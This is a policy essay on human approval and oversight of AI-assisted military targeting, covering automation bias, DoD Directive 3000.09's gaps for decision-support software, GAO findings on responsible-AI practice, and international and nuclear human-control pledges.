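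People approved the attacks on Flight 655, the Tornado and the Minab school, so human approval does not guarantee a correct decision. It can still help. Captain Rogers held fire at 20 miles because he wanted confirmation, and American officers stood down their forces after false alarms. The difference was what people knew and how much time they had. Approval is useful when the person has information from outside the system, enough time to use it, and permission to refuse without being punished for slowing the operation.

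An armed force can test whether its approval step works by having supervisors secretly add proposals with known errors during an exercise. The approval rate alone can't show this, because an office that approves 1,000 of 1,000 proposals may have received excellent proposals or may have stopped reading them. If reviewers catch none of 20 planted proposals, their true rate of catching such errors is probably below 14%, at 95% confidence. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including errors in data that every reviewer trusts.

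Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each attack that involves AI-generated targets. This could encourage checking, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability as a factor in automation bias. But if that person lacks the time or independent information to check the targets, naming them would only make them easier to blame.

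### The military case for speed

Armed forces have good reasons to want fast software. ARI, which supports legal limits, accepts that modern sensors produce more data than people can sort, and that the side that observes and decides faster has an advantage in battle. It considers autonomy most useful when an enemy jams communications, because a drone that must wait for permission is then useless. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, goes further and states, according to NDTV, that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

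The case for acting quickly is strong when stopping a missile that will arrive in a minute, but weaker when attacking a building that has stood in the same place for ten years, on a date the attacker has chosen. Waiting to attack the building also has risks, since a commander may leave or the attacker may lose the element of surprise, but these risks vary by target.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight and also target at machine speed. He wants them to redesign oversight, and before the systems are fully integrated, he wants allied governments to agree which judgements must stay human. British targeting doctrine usefully has a legal adviser answer whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser answer whether it should. A lawful strike might still split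 a coalition or anger a country whose help is needed to end the war, and no fixed rule settles whether to go ahead.

Staff can do much of the work before a crisis by updating lists of schools and hospitals, deciding which warnings justify moving aircraft and which could ever justify firing, and agreeing who may stop an attack. They can then slow down only for the targets that most need checking. If 200 of 1,000 proposed targets are fixed buildings with old records, an extra half hour of checking for each takes 100 hours of staff time, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. Software can help by quickly finding those 200 and searching public maps for anything that contradicts the records. This helps only if commanders spend the time saved on checks, which they reportedly did not do before the attack on Iran.

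### Directive 3000.09 and what it leaves out

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued the main American policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. It requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the weapons must have shown adequate performance under realistic conditions. Weapons that contain AI must also follow the department's AI ethics principles.

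Software that ranks buildings for an air strike is neither kind of weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that because such software shapes the use of force without carrying it out, policymakers presume that it preserves human judgement and have therefore neglected it. In their view, the system narrows the options before a person sees them. A commander who picks from five ranked options still makes a decision, but may never see the options the system left out.

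They want the directive to require careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage, records that auditors can inspect, and a legal review of the software as a "means or method of warfare". *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS at the National Defense University, also finds the directive's scope too narrow for recent AI.

One objection to the memo's proposal is that decision-support systems already fall under the laws of war and the targeting doctrine, which warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". A weapons directive that covered all such software might also burden harmless tools such as weather forecasts, although the memo's central demands concern software that generates targets or recommends lethal force. More review might not have saved the school in Minab, because staff had reviewed the site several times using the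 same wrong record. The proposed rule would be stronger if it required at least one review to use a source outside the targeting database.

The directive is also an internal policy that the Pentagon can change without Congress. Aerospace America's *Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Warfare* argues for legislation for this reason. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, which fell in early September, and required annual reviews after that. It did not tell the Pentagon to add decision-support systems to the directive. A separate clause ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems, and that policy could cover them.

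*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July that the update should sharpen the existing definitions. Clearer definitions would help classify weapons on the border between autonomous and semi-autonomous, but they would not cover software such as Maven unless the Pentagon also widened the scope. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued the update.

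### What the Pentagon has put into practice

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. Its six principles for responsible AI, from a 2021 memo, include verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them for identifying targets or supporting tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results.

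Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, and 10 projects are too few to give a reliable rate for all 300. Still, the answers show that some teams are building systems without a settled plan for noticing when accuracy falls.

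In 2023, the office that helps manage education about the principles had permission to hire 10 people. By February 2026 it had hired three, or about one person for every 100 projects, and GAO thought the office was unlikely to fill the remaining posts. CSET has proposed placing a responsible-AI officer in military units to spread knowledge and record mishaps, which would require many more people.

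Trump's memorandum also ordered an AI curriculum for national security staff within 120 days, covering the capabilities and limitations of current systems. Teaching the limitations is sensible, but a general course may not cover which records Maven checks. Palantir's new checks on target intelligence are more specific, but the cuts to the civilian-harm teams removed people who could have given an independent view.

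### Promises between governments

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its capabilities and limits, make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in an international law journal, discusses the launch. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not. It is not legally binding and has no inspectors, so a state can endorse it without training its officers well.

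The United Nations has two overlapping discussions, one about autonomous weapons and a newer one about military AI in general. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI, and Erskine's collection was submitted to the Secretary-General in response. The collection describes automation bias as one of four complications that AI brings to decisions about going to war. The submission has no legal force, and the resolution is a recommendation. In June 2026 governments held informal exchanges on military AI, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) was a briefing for them. Such talks can lead to a treaty, but they impose no duty to train operators or test their reliance on AI. The existing laws of war do bind states, and they include a duty to verify targets.

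Nuclear powers have made narrower promises. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 promise is broader because "informing" covers the warning systems used to detect an attack. A government could keep the 2024 promise and still act on a false alarm if the person giving the order believed it. Neither promise is a treaty or includes a way to verify compliance.

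American guidance issued under Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security also forbade removing humans from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Trump's memorandum rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, and its public text does not mention nuclear weapons. This makes the current rule harder for a rival to see, although the United States may not have loosened human control, because other policies remain and the new memorandum provides for a classified annex. Luba Zatsepina, another contributor to Erskine's collection, recommends that nuclear states exchange data and do joint research on AI safety. Benjamin Zala proposes regular talks to agree on dangers and red lines.

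After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Such a channel could interrupt escalation after a mistaken attack or a false warning by letting one government explain what happened before the other responds. It would work only if officials answered quickly and could support their explanation with evidence. Existing lines have failed at this, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

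Two Democratic members of Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, have described the kind of incident for which such a channel might be needed. In a letter to Trump, they wrote that the American military had prepared to intercept a misidentified ship, and that this "could have easily precipitated a war with China". FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that they cited the incident as an example of AI misuse. The published account does not establish what the software got wrong, who noticed the mistake, or whether anyone told China.
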